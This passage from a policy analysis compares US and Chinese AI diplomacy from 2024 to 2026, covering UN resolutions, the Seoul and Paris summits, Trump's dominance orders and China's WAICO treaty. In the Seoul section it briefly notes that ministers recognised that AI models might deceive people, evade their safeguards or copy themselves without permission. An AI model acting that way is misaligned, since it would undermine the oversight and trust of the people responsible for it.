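China's text is also much milder than the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi had announced the previous October. The Initiative claimed equal rights to develop and use AI, which the resolution reduced to "equal opportunities", and only "while respecting intellectual property rights". The resolution also replaced the Initiative's attack on technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures with a sentence of concern about "actions inconsistent with international law". The US government regards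 its chip controls as lawful, so it could accept that sentence without conceding anything.

Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) reports four rounds of consultations with member states. During these, China probably gave up the sharper language to win Western sponsors. The official *Science and Technology Daily* still said that the resolution embodied the Initiative's core principles (Li, *UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation*, 2024).

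### The limits in both texts

Like the American resolution, the Chinese one leaves out military AI, and it states that it "does not touch" the subject. The line between civilian and military AI is hard to draw. A model that finds diseased crops in satellite photographs can, with some retraining, find missile launchers, and a government could develop it under a farming programme without departing from either resolution.

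China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters in July that the military side of AI was also very important and that China broadly supported a separate General Assembly resolution on it. The Assembly adopted one that December, but it mainly asked governments for their views. At a summit on military AI in Seoul in September, China declined to endorse a "blueprint for action" on matters such as human oversight and risk assessment. *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024), published by the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, describes China's reasons as probably strategic. India and Israel also attended but did not endorse the blueprint.

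The Chinese text also repeats the American condition that technology transfer take place only "on mutually agreed terms". When the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, introduced resolution 78/265, she said the United States understood this to mean "a voluntary basis" (verbatim record of the UN General Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting*, 2024). If a health ministry in Malawi cited either resolution to request a diagnostic model from an American company, the company could therefore cite the same paragraph to refuse.

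Resolution 78/311 provides no new money. Its only task with a deadline is a report on the difficulties that developing countries face, which the Secretary-General had to produce "within existing resources" for the session that began in September 2025.

Countries can have reservations about a resolution even when the Assembly adopts it without a vote. Mexico's delegate tried to explain her country's position on the American text shortly after its adoption, but the Assembly's president refused to let her continue because he had already closed the agenda item.

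### Why each sponsored the other's text

China was not among the 55 countries named as sponsors on the 11 March version of the American draft. According to Axios, Thomas-Greenfield had been working since December to secure China's support. Just before the adoption, a UN official read out a list of additional sponsors that included China.

Fu's remarks after the Assembly adopted China's text are the best evidence for common ground. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that he called the two resolutions complementary, thanked the United States for its "positive role" and looked forward to closer cooperation with it on AI. Chinese diplomats seldom thank Washington in public. Officials on both sides had also spent months on the wording, which gave them some practice in agreeing on definitions.

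In the same press conference, Fu attacked a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He said that American actions did not foster an inclusive business environment, echoing paragraph 6 of China's newly adopted resolution, which the United States had co-sponsored. The two governments had agreed to that phrase twice within four months but disagreed about what it required. The American resolution in March had used it in a passage about collaboration between governments, companies and researchers, whereas China's made it a separate demand on "the international community", which China then applied to the Treasury.

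Each government also presented its resolution as a success for its own leadership. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, linked the American text to the president's aim of "restoring our American leadership at the United Nations" and said it addressed the priorities of many developing countries (Sullivan (2024), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). Xinhua put "China leads" in its July headline. The South China Morning Post called the adoption "a diplomatic win for Beijing" (Razdan, in *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*).

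Each government's sponsorship of the other's text is consistent with both readings. A government that wanted cooperation would have sponsored its rival's draft, but so would one that cared only about votes. Opposing a text about helping poor countries would have offended the countries it was courting, while supporting a non-binding text had almost no downside.

Just over a hundred countries sponsored both the American and Chinese resolutions, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, according to a comparison of the March record with the UN General Assembly's list for the Chinese draft. About forty sponsored only the Chinese text, including Russia, Iran, Cuba and Syria. About twenty sponsored only the American one, including India and the Philippines. Of the eleven UN members that had diplomatic relations with Taiwan at the time, five sponsored the American text and none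 sponsored the Chinese one.

Older loyalties therefore influenced a few governments, but most developing countries accepted both resolutions. This was sensible, since supporting one did not require them to give up the other. At their request, the American negotiators also added language on the threat that AI poses to jobs, and on electricity and broadband as conditions for fair access. The South Centre (2024), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, accepted the Chinese resolution's stated aim, describing it as AI that is ethical, equitable and "beneficial to all".

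### Seoul, where China did not sign

South Korea and the UK held the successor to the Bletchley summit on 21 and 22 May, between the two resolutions. The summit is a useful comparison because its audience was smaller and richer. If the two rivals had been getting closer to agreement on AI safety, they should have found it easier to agree there than in the General Assembly, where safety was one subject among many.

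The summit kept Bletchley's invitation list and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, which calls for cooperation on AI to advance "human well-being", narrow digital divides, and "protect and promote democratic values". China was not asked to sign, and its leaders would have had trouble with the phrase about democratic values.

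The following day's Ministerial Statement does not mention democratic values and uses universal language throughout. It repeats Bletchley's "for the good of all" and adds that countries should share the benefits of AI equitably. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed it. China is not on any of the signatory lists in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. But *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the governments at the ministers' sessions.

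China did not explain why it stayed off the list. It may have resented its exclusion from the leaders' session, or preferred to deal with AI at the UN, where it has more allies. It may also have objected to the substance, because the ministers went further than Bletchley on safety. They recognised that a model might be able to deceive people, evade its safeguards or copy itself without permission, and they planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe. This applies only to "commercially or publicly available" systems, so a secret military model would have been outside the discussion in Seoul too.

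Whichever explanation is right, China supported language about benefiting all humanity at the United Nations in New York, where developing countries were watching, but declined to sign similar language in Seoul. This fits the competition for votes better than a growing agreement on safety.

Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, was one of sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that signed the summit's firmest promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to define the risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep those risks below its own threshold. Keeping this promise would require real restraint, but the commitments were voluntary, and a company could change its threshold if it found it inconvenient.

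### Money, computing power and workshops

Both governments brought offers to New York that September. On the 22nd, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. One of its objectives is to strengthen the international governance of AI "for the benefit of humanity". Like the two resolutions, the Compact covers only the non-military domain and is not binding. It led to an international scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular global dialogue, both of which the Assembly set up the following year, according to the United Nations. On funding, governments agreed only to consider ways of collecting voluntary contributions for capacity building.

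The next day Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, announced a partnership with eight companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, to widen access to AI in developing countries. Together the companies promised more than $100 million, including computing credits, access to models, training and support for local data. That was about one-eighteenth of the Pentagon's 2024 budget request for AI, and most of it came from companies with a commercial interest in wider use of AI.

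China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented his government's plan two days later at a meeting that China held with Zambia. According to UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*, one aim of the meeting was to help countries "equally share the fruits" of AI. The plan, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024), lists ten actions. Nine begin with some version of the statement that China "is ready to" do something, such as build joint laboratories, develop language data or share methods of testing AI. China promises to hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, which is the only number in the list.

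The plan promises no sum of money and no chips. Advanced chips would have been difficult for China to give away, since it was struggling to buy enough for itself. Training and open models were easier to offer. The United States could offer computing power, which the chip rules helped to keep scarce in China. Each side offered what it could most easily spare, and neither gave up an advantage over the other.

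Domestic politics soon threatened the American promises. When Thomas-Greenfield introduced the March resolution, she cited a half-billion-dollar effort led by Vice President Harris to help women take part in the digital economy. In January 2025 President Trump froze most foreign aid, and by July his administration had closed USAID, the agency that ran much of that aid. The companies' $100 million did not depend on the aid budget, but there seems to be no full public account of how much they delivered.

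The United States also turned against the framework of its own resolution, 78/265, which presents AI throughout as a means of achieving the 2030 Agenda, the UN's development goals. According to the United Nations, the American delegate dissociated her country from another resolution in 2025 because it reaffirmed that agenda. China did continue to hold workshops, which are cheap and easy to count. Neither government could have made the other keep its promises, and developing countries had no way to compel either.

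### Geneva, Washington and Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first formal government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May, as Biden and Xi had agreed the previous November. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. Both sides later called the talks constructive, but they issued no joint statement, and no second round took place before Biden left office.

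On 24 October Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, whose title begins "Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Its three aims are for the United States to lead the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, make greater use of AI for national security, and build international rules. Biden ordered federal agencies to protect American developers from foreign spies, attract skilled people from abroad and adopt powerful models faster.

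By the standard used here, the memorandum is a dominance strategy, though one with more safeguards than most. It also required the State Department's strategy for international AI rules to include guidance on engaging competitors, which Biden's 2023 order had left out. Seven months earlier, the United States had asked the General Assembly to promote AI for the benefit of all, in a resolution that did not cover military AI.

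Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November. According to both the White House and the Chinese summary of the meeting, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no agreement, but the commitment was new for China. The United States, the UK and France had already made such a commitment in 2022, and the military blueprint that China had declined to endorse in September included a similar line on nuclear weapons.

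The Lima understanding is better evidence of common ground than the sponsorship of the resolutions. It concerns a danger that both governments have reason to fear, and few votes depended on it. It also covers one specific decision, the use of nuclear weapons, which Schmidt's Commission had wanted to reserve for humans in 2021. The understanding served both presidents whether or not anyone else benefited, so neither needed to promise anything to humanity.

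The American and Chinese statement on keeping a human in charge of missile launches is a weak restraint. Human control was already American policy, and China is not known to have planned anything else, so neither country clearly gave up a step it wanted to take. No inspector could check how either would launch its missiles. The wording also leaves a gap. An AI system could detect an apparent attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, and a president with a few minutes to decide might simply accept the recommendation, which would still count as a human decision.

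The understanding did not extend to the rest of the US-China rivalry either. On 2 December, sixteen days after the Lima meeting, the Biden administration again tightened its chip restrictions on China.

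## The United States turns to dominance and refuses the Paris statement, 2025

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's AI order, President Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It made it American policy to maintain and strengthen the country's "global AI dominance in order to promote human flourishing", a competitive economy and national security.

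The sentence combines a dominance strategy with a kind of universal-benefit clause by making dominance the means to human flourishing. Trump did not explain in the order how dominance would lead to flourishing. "Human" presumably includes foreigners, but the only beneficiaries he named were "all Americans", who could expect a brighter future.

Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to find any measures under Biden's order that hindered the new policy, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind them. Human flourishing was part of the policy, so an official could in principle have defended a safeguard by arguing that people flourish when AI is safe, but few were likely to try under an order about removing barriers.

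### The Paris statement

France and India held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, about ten times as many as the British had admitted to their summit at Bletchley Park, according to the CSIS paper *France's AI Action Summit*. President Macron wanted to show optimism about AI and attract investors to France.

The summit produced a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with a list of signatories. The statement has six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, sustainability, and coordination in international governance.

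The Paris statement's universal-benefit clause appears in a passage about a new platform for public-interest AI, which is meant to advance "the public interest of all, for all and by all". "By all" suggests that everyone would share in decisions, an idea most declarations leave out, but the statement gives nobody a vote. The platform is a project of its founding members, so the other signatories took on no duty to pay for it.

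On governance, the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start the global dialogue and the scientific panel that the UN had planned in the Global Digital Compact. They also called for a "global reflection" on subjects including humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, so the statement does not exclude military AI as the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024 did. It sets no limits on military AI, however, and devotes one paragraph to safety.

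Canada's list of signatories has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission; Climate Action gives a later count of 61 countries. Seven African governments are on Canada's list, compared with three at Bletchley. China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and most of the other close allies of the United States signed. China gave up nothing in the AI race by signing and received a small courtesy, since the statement lists its annual World AI Conference in Shanghai among the next milestones.

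Other signatories were also trying to lead in AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the summit that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs". CSIS reported that she announced 50 billion euros from the Commission on top of 150 billion that companies and investors had pledged.

### Vance's offer

JD Vance, the American vice-president, spoke on the second day. In the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He said that the United States led the world in AI and planned to keep doing so, and that his government would make sure companies built the most powerful systems in America, with American chips.

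Vance insisted that the United States did not want to go it alone and hoped to partner with "all of you", but he attached conditions. He wanted other governments to write rules that encourage AI and to stop "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, as he thought the EU had done with its laws on online content and data protection. He also wanted them to refuse cheap technology from authoritarian states, arguing that accepting it would chain their countries to a master. He did not name China, but few listeners can have doubted that he meant it.

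A New York Times report, *Vance in First Foreign Speech Tells Europe That U.S. Will Dominate A.I* (2025), describes how Vance went out of his way to distance himself from the Bletchley summit and from the speech his predecessor, Kamala Harris, gave in London at the time. The headline is blunter than the speech, in which Vance spoke of American leadership but never of American dominance.

Vance also reversed one of the Biden administration's arguments. At Bletchley, Raimondo had wanted to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. In Paris, Vance described holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and said that such weapons were dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". He concluded that countries like his own should not hold back.

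### What Washington and London refused

The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris statement. The American government declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, so any account of them relies on the speech, the text and reports from people close to the talks.

The goal of universal benefit is an unlikely reason for the US refusal. Vance closed his speech by urging the delegates to use AI to improve "the wellbeing of our nations and their peoples". The words "people and the planet" in the statement's title also appear in the OECD's AI principles, which Trump's first administration accepted in May 2019. But Vance's firm promises were to Americans. He said that all Americans would benefit and that American workers would have a seat at the table, and he invited foreigners to do business.

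The statement's support for international governance is a much more likely reason for the refusal. Signing would have meant backing new UN bodies on AI, and CSIS reported that American officials disliked the statement's focus on multilateralism. Vance was open to some international rules. He wanted a "regulatory regime" abroad that would help AI companies grow, much as Trump's 2019 order had sought open markets for them.

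The Americans reportedly also objected to the passages on the environment, inclusivity and diversity. The objection to the environmental passages fits Trump's decision on 20 January to leave the Paris climate agreement and Vance's complaint in his speech that friendly countries were driving reliable power off their grids. The objection to inclusion is harder to interpret. In the statement, inclusion mostly concerns access for poorer countries, and the "diversity of the AI ecosystem" seems to mean a range of developers and tools. In American politics, the same words are associated with the diversity programmes that Trump had ordered federal agencies to end, so an official could have wanted them removed without opposing wider access to AI for poorer countries.

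Britain gave different reasons for not signing. Ministers thought the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with harder questions of national security. Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated this five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, adding that the government had agreed with much of the text. Britain had signed separate summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it evidently did not object to environmental commitments in general.

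Some people found the British explanation unconvincing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint anything in the statement that the government disagreed with (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Britain's own Bletchley Declaration was no clearer about global governance, although it covered dangers such as cyberattacks much more fully. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) quotes Downing Street's claim that the text did not reflect its position on opportunity and security. The government denied that it was following Washington. Within days it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits its stated concern about security but would also have pleased the Americans.

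Some people who worried more about AI than either government did criticized the statement. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, welcomed some of the change in emphasis since Bletchley but thought that governments had missed a chance to agree on global governance. A country's decision not to sign is therefore poor evidence that it cared less about humanity than the signatories did.

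Rivals may still have learned more from the American refusal than they would have from a signature. Signing would have been easy, and refusing caused some embarrassment in front of allies, which suggests that officials took the statement's wording seriously and expected it to cause trouble later.

### The race plan and the export programme

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025 in response to the January order. The 28-page plan contains more than 90 policy actions, from faster permits for data centres to the security of supply chains. In its introduction, which Chiang reproduces, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, his AI and cryptocurrency adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that the "AI race is America's to win" and called the plan "our roadmap to victory".

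Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, identifies China as the opponent. The plan's introduction compares the contest to the space race and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. A rival that accepted this prediction would have a strong reason to speed up.

The Trump administration kept the phrase "human flourishing" but narrowed its meaning. In January, Trump used it without tying it to any country. In July, the White House promised a golden age of human flourishing, competitiveness and security "for the American people", according to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* (2025).

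The plan presents other countries mainly as customers and allies. Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* (2025) summarises the plan's export programme, in which the Commerce and State Departments work with industry to supply American AI abroad. Under a separate order Trump signed the same day, groups of companies were to propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and name the countries they wanted to sell to. The government could then help with loans, guarantees or technical advice. For example, a health ministry might buy a diagnostic system together with the computing power to run it, and borrow part of the price from an American agency.

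Such a sale could help patients more than another workshop or resolution would. If the financing is generous, it could also reach more people than the $100 million partnership Blinken announced in 2024. But CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* describes the order's purpose as worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models to secure continued American dominance. Rubio wanted to ensure that "the world continues to run on American technology", according to the White House (2025). The plan offers the packages to countries willing to join an American alliance, so a government that prefers to stay neutral might have to wait.

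The plan also encourages American developers to release free models that anyone can download and adapt. This would benefit users almost everywhere, but the plan supports it partly because such models could become global standards and so have strategic value. China was already giving its own models away, and the United States did not want the world to build on those instead.

Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* (2025) describes another part of the programme, countering adversaries in international bodies. The plan criticises burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct and Chinese influence on standards for surveillance. The bodies it mentions include the OECD and the G20, whose AI principles the first Trump administration had endorsed.

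### Kratsios at the Security Council

South Korea convened a Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that his government "totally" rejected any attempt by international organisations to impose central control or global governance on AI. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that he argued "bureaucratic management" was not the way to a flourishing future.

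Nobody at the UN was close to having centralized control over AI. The next day the General Assembly opened its global dialogue, a meeting where governments exchange views on civilian AI, as Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* explains. The new scientific panel could write reports but had no regulatory power. Kratsios may have wanted to stop these bodies before they grew. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic account of the speech, presents it as notice that the UN would not dictate American policy.

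The administration was still open to some international cooperation involving AI. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system that everyone could trust, and that he hoped the UN would play a constructive part. The proposal had little detail, but it suggested that he would accept international checks on a specific danger if Washington led the work.

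Besides defending sovereignty, Kratsios described concern about social equity, climate "catastrophism" and existential risk (the risk that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future) as an "ideological fixation", CSIS reported. Equity and climate resemble two subjects that American officials had reportedly disliked in Paris. This supports the usual explanation of the February refusal, although a speech given in September cannot prove it.

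The remark about existential risk matters more for the race. In the Trust case described by Roussel and colleagues, each state will pause if it is sure enough that the other also fears catastrophe. At Bletchley, the United States had signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Chinese officials who listened to Kratsios had reason to think that the United States had become less afraid of catastrophe and would keep racing even if China stopped.

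Axios (2025) warned that if AI caused a disaster, the United States might be outside any global agreement on how to deal with it. Most of the leading AI companies were American, so such an agreement would lack the government best placed to order them to act. Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* noted that the American tone in the Council had changed from earlier debates. Kratsios repeated his rejection of global AI governance in New Delhi in February 2026, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), shortly before the United States endorsed the declaration of the summit there.

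### The orders of late 2025

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission to speed up scientific research by giving AI systems access to federal data and supercomputers. The order describes a race for global technology dominance and compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. If the programme finds new materials or medicines, people in many countries could eventually benefit, as they have from other American science. But the comparison suggests a priority other than shared benefit, since the Manhattan Project's leaders kept its results secret.

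In December, Trump signed another order, aimed at American states that had passed their own AI laws, which directed the Justice Department to challenge some of those laws in court. According to its opening sentence, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *US executive orders*, leadership in AI will promote national and economic security and "dominance across many domains". In January, dominance had been presented as a way to promote human flourishing, but this sentence makes it one of the goals of leadership and doesn't mention flourishing. Trump was also using competition with foreign rivals as an argument against domestic regulation, as critics of AI race rhetoric had predicted years before.

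The National Security Strategy, which the White House released the same month, says the United States wants its technology and standards, especially in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, to drive the world forward. On this view, other countries would still advance, but the United States would choose the direction.

### How much had changed since Biden

| Subject | Biden, 2023–2024 | Trump, 2025 |
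|---|---|---|
| Aim | To lead in technology and in safeguards | "Global AI dominance" |
| Beneficiaries | "The whole world" | "Human flourishing", and more often Americans |
| China | Talks on safety, tighter chip controls | A race to win, though with some chip sales |
| Poorer countries | Non-binding pledges of funds, training and computing power | Exports of American AI, with government finance |
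| United Nations | Led a General Assembly resolution | Rejected global governance |
| Government testing of models | A new AI Safety Institute | The same institute under a new name |

Biden had already used much of Trump's language about leadership. He had promised to keep the companies of the future in America, and the title of his 2024 security memorandum began with American leadership. In his last week in office, he signed an order on the infrastructure needed for American "economic competitiveness" in AI, according to CounselStack. Trump revoked that order on the day he published the Action Plan and replaced it with one meant to get data centres approved faster.

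"Dominance" is a stronger word than "leadership" because it implies that other countries are subordinate. Biden's officials could claim to lead by writing good safeguards, which other countries could copy without losing anything. The change also removed duties from officials. Biden's order had told the State Department to work on AI standards and global development, and once the order was revoked, officials no longer had to finish that work under it.

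The pledges that Trump dropped had required little of the United States, which kept tightening its chip controls while they were in force. How much their loss affects the race depends on how far Beijing had believed them. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, with hidden capabilities, losing the pledge raises the risk of disaster by about two percentage points if rivals had believed it with a probability of 0.1, and by about eleven points if they had believed it with a probability of 0.5. After three rounds of chip restrictions, Beijing's belief was probably closer to 0.1.

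### Whether American leadership benefits everyone

The administration never set out in one place its case that American dominance in AI would benefit everyone, but Vance, Rubio and Kratsios supplied most of the steps. According to this case, useful AI comes from companies that are free to experiment, and the United States has given its companies more freedom and capital than any other country has. Global regulation would slow them down and delay new medicines and cheaper services for everyone. Countries that cannot build advanced AI can buy it from America. If they don't, they will probably buy it from an authoritarian state that may use it to spy on them.

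GPS, the satellite navigation system, is a good precedent. The American military built and controls it, and billions of people use it for free. No treaty compelled the United States to share it, and foreign farmers and ambulance drivers have gained a great deal without any say in how it runs. Supporters of the administration could fairly ask what comparable benefit the wording of a UN resolution has produced.

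GPS also illustrates the critics' worry. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one. Europe, Russia and China all built their own systems, partly to avoid depending on American decisions. A hospital or tax office that runs on American AI would depend on it more heavily than on GPS, because the AI would need regular updates. A foreign government could lose access over an unrelated dispute.

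Kratsios answered that American technology would help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems". A country could keep its data at home and adapt a model to its own language, but it would still rely on American suppliers for new chips, and under the Action Plan those suppliers would bring American standards with them. Chinese suppliers would create a similar dependence, so a small country may have to choose between two patrons or rely partly on each. That choice gives it some bargaining power, provided neither patron wins outright.

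The Worldcrunch analysis *Why The Paris AI Summit Was Far More About Politics Than Technology* complained more broadly that Washington had given up on multilateralism and now seemed to believe in the survival of the fittest. This is unfair to the export programme, which offers other countries something they want. The complaint is fairer about decision-making, because only the American government and the companies would set the terms on which the rest of the world gets AI.

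The case for dominance also depends on the United States building safe systems and selling them widely. If it does, most countries could end up better off than under a weak global agreement. But the model of racing implies that a contest over a larger prize tempts every developer to cut corners, and the effects of a serious accident would spread beyond the winner's borders. Vance said in Paris that safety concerns would not all "go out the window", and the administration kept some testing of advanced models, mainly for national security threats. But it offered other governments no assurance that a company would have to stop if a test went badly.

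## China's action plan and its new AI organisation, 2025–2026

On 26 July 2025, China released a plan for governing AI worldwide at its annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. The White House had published its plan for winning the AI race three days earlier. The timing was probably a coincidence, because in January Trump had set his advisers a deadline and the conference takes place every July. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity".

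Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and nobody can be shut out, as with the beam of a lighthouse. Parts of AI come close, such as published methods and models that anyone can download, because using them does not use them up. But chips, electricity and engineers' time are limited, and their owners can refuse to share them. The sentence applies the term to AI as a whole, so it makes more sense as a statement of what AI ought to be.

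### Thirteen points

Most of the plan's thirteen points are appeals. They use phrases such as "We need to" and "We call for", and the text has no list of the governments that make up the "we". The table gives the points that come nearest to naming an action. (The Global South means, roughly, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.)

| Point | Action | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
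| 4 | Build power supplies, data centres and computing power, and help the Global South use AI | "We" |
| 5 | Set up open-source communities and let "non-sensitive technology resources" flow openly | "We" |
| 8 | Agree on technical standards, with a role for the established international bodies | Standards bodies and industry |
| 10 | Test AI for risks and share information about threats | "We" |
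| 11 | Support the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI | "We" |
| 12 | Joint laboratories, training, shared datasets, recognition of each other's safety assessments | "Leading countries in AI" |

Point 12 comes closest to an offer, but it only encourages leading countries to do these things, and none of the points includes a sum of money or a deadline. A ministry in Zambia that wanted a joint laboratory would still have had to ask for one. China's capacity-building plan of September 2024 was more specific, promising ten workshops.

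The word "non-sensitive" in point 5 allows broad exceptions, because each government can decide what is sensitive. Washington could classify advanced chips as sensitive and continue to withhold them. Beijing could do the same with its methods for processing rare earths, whose export it already restricts.

The plan also omits military AI, which the 2023 Initiative covered, and human rights, which China's 2024 General Assembly resolution covered. It does deal with privacy, bias and the interests of women and children.

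Jun Wu, of Fudan University in Shanghai, likes the plan's emphasis on putting AI to use and thinks it could help narrow the digital divide. But Wu (2025) concludes in *From innovation to deployment* that the plan's promises of inclusion are "state-centric and lack operational substance". Wu's examples include fair technology transfer, for which the plan has no mechanism, and green computing, which means little without independent checks of the carbon accounts.

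### From a proposal to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in his opening address to the 2025 conference. He warned that AI could become the "exclusive game" of a few countries or companies. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research centre, took this as a reference to the United States and to firms such as OpenAI that keep their models private.

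Xi Jinping told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025 that WAICO could set rules and that AI should be "for the benefit of people in all countries and regions", according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Trump, WAICO's most important opponent, had already flown home after agreeing with Xi to relax some trade and technology controls for a year. Xi also asked at the summit for the "free circulation" of green technologies, industries that China dominates.

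No country formally announced that it would join until nearly a year after Li's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) summarises the organisation's purpose as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair" and promoting its orderly development "to benefit all humanity". Another objective is wider access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

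Unlike the AI declarations since 2023, the agreement is a treaty. But its phrase about humanity states the organisation's purpose, much as Article II of the IAEA Statute does for that agency. As far as the official summaries show, the phrase does not specify what any member must share.

China's legislature ratified the treaty establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation on 6 November 2026 (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it and that this showed China's sincerity (Yicai, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026).

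Russia accepted the treaty by government decree later that month. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, from the Russian business site Клерк.ру, gives 26 November as the date of entry into force, in one sentence for the treaty and in another for the decree. The date seems more likely to be the decree's. Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* reports that the Russian foreign ministry still had to notify Beijing of the acceptance. It is therefore uncertain whether WAICO legally existed by the end of November.

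Little is public about how WAICO will work. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that it was still finalising its leadership and governance after the signing. In November, Guo was still describing preparations. Xinhua's summary of the agreement does not mention voting rules, a budget or inspections. How far members share in decisions will depend on whether Tanzania's vote counts as much as China's, as it does in the IAEA's General Conference, and on who pays the staff in Shanghai.

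### Members and absentees

The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more governments signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Qianlong, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026). By November there were 38 founding members, about a fifth of the countries in the United Nations.

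CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) calls the original 29 members "countries in the Global South", a loose description, since they include Russia and Serbia. Several members have long faced American sanctions, but Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam, which trade heavily with both the United States and China, also joined. Membership is therefore poor evidence that a government has taken Beijing's side.

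No G7 or EU country signed in July. India was also absent, as the newsletter God of Prompt noted, although it held the presidency of the BRICS group of emerging economies and had hosted the New Delhi summit five months earlier. India had sponsored the American resolution on AI in 2024 but not the Chinese one, so its absence was not very surprising.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He added that technology that will shape humanity's future "must be shaped by all humanity", and that every nation needed a say.

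WAICO can only partly fulfil this promise of a say in AI. The organisation is open to all sovereign states, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, so any government that wants to join presumably can. But membership gives Ethiopia no influence over what OpenAI or Google builds, because the United States, which regulates them, is not a member. The UN's global dialogue already includes both the United States and China.

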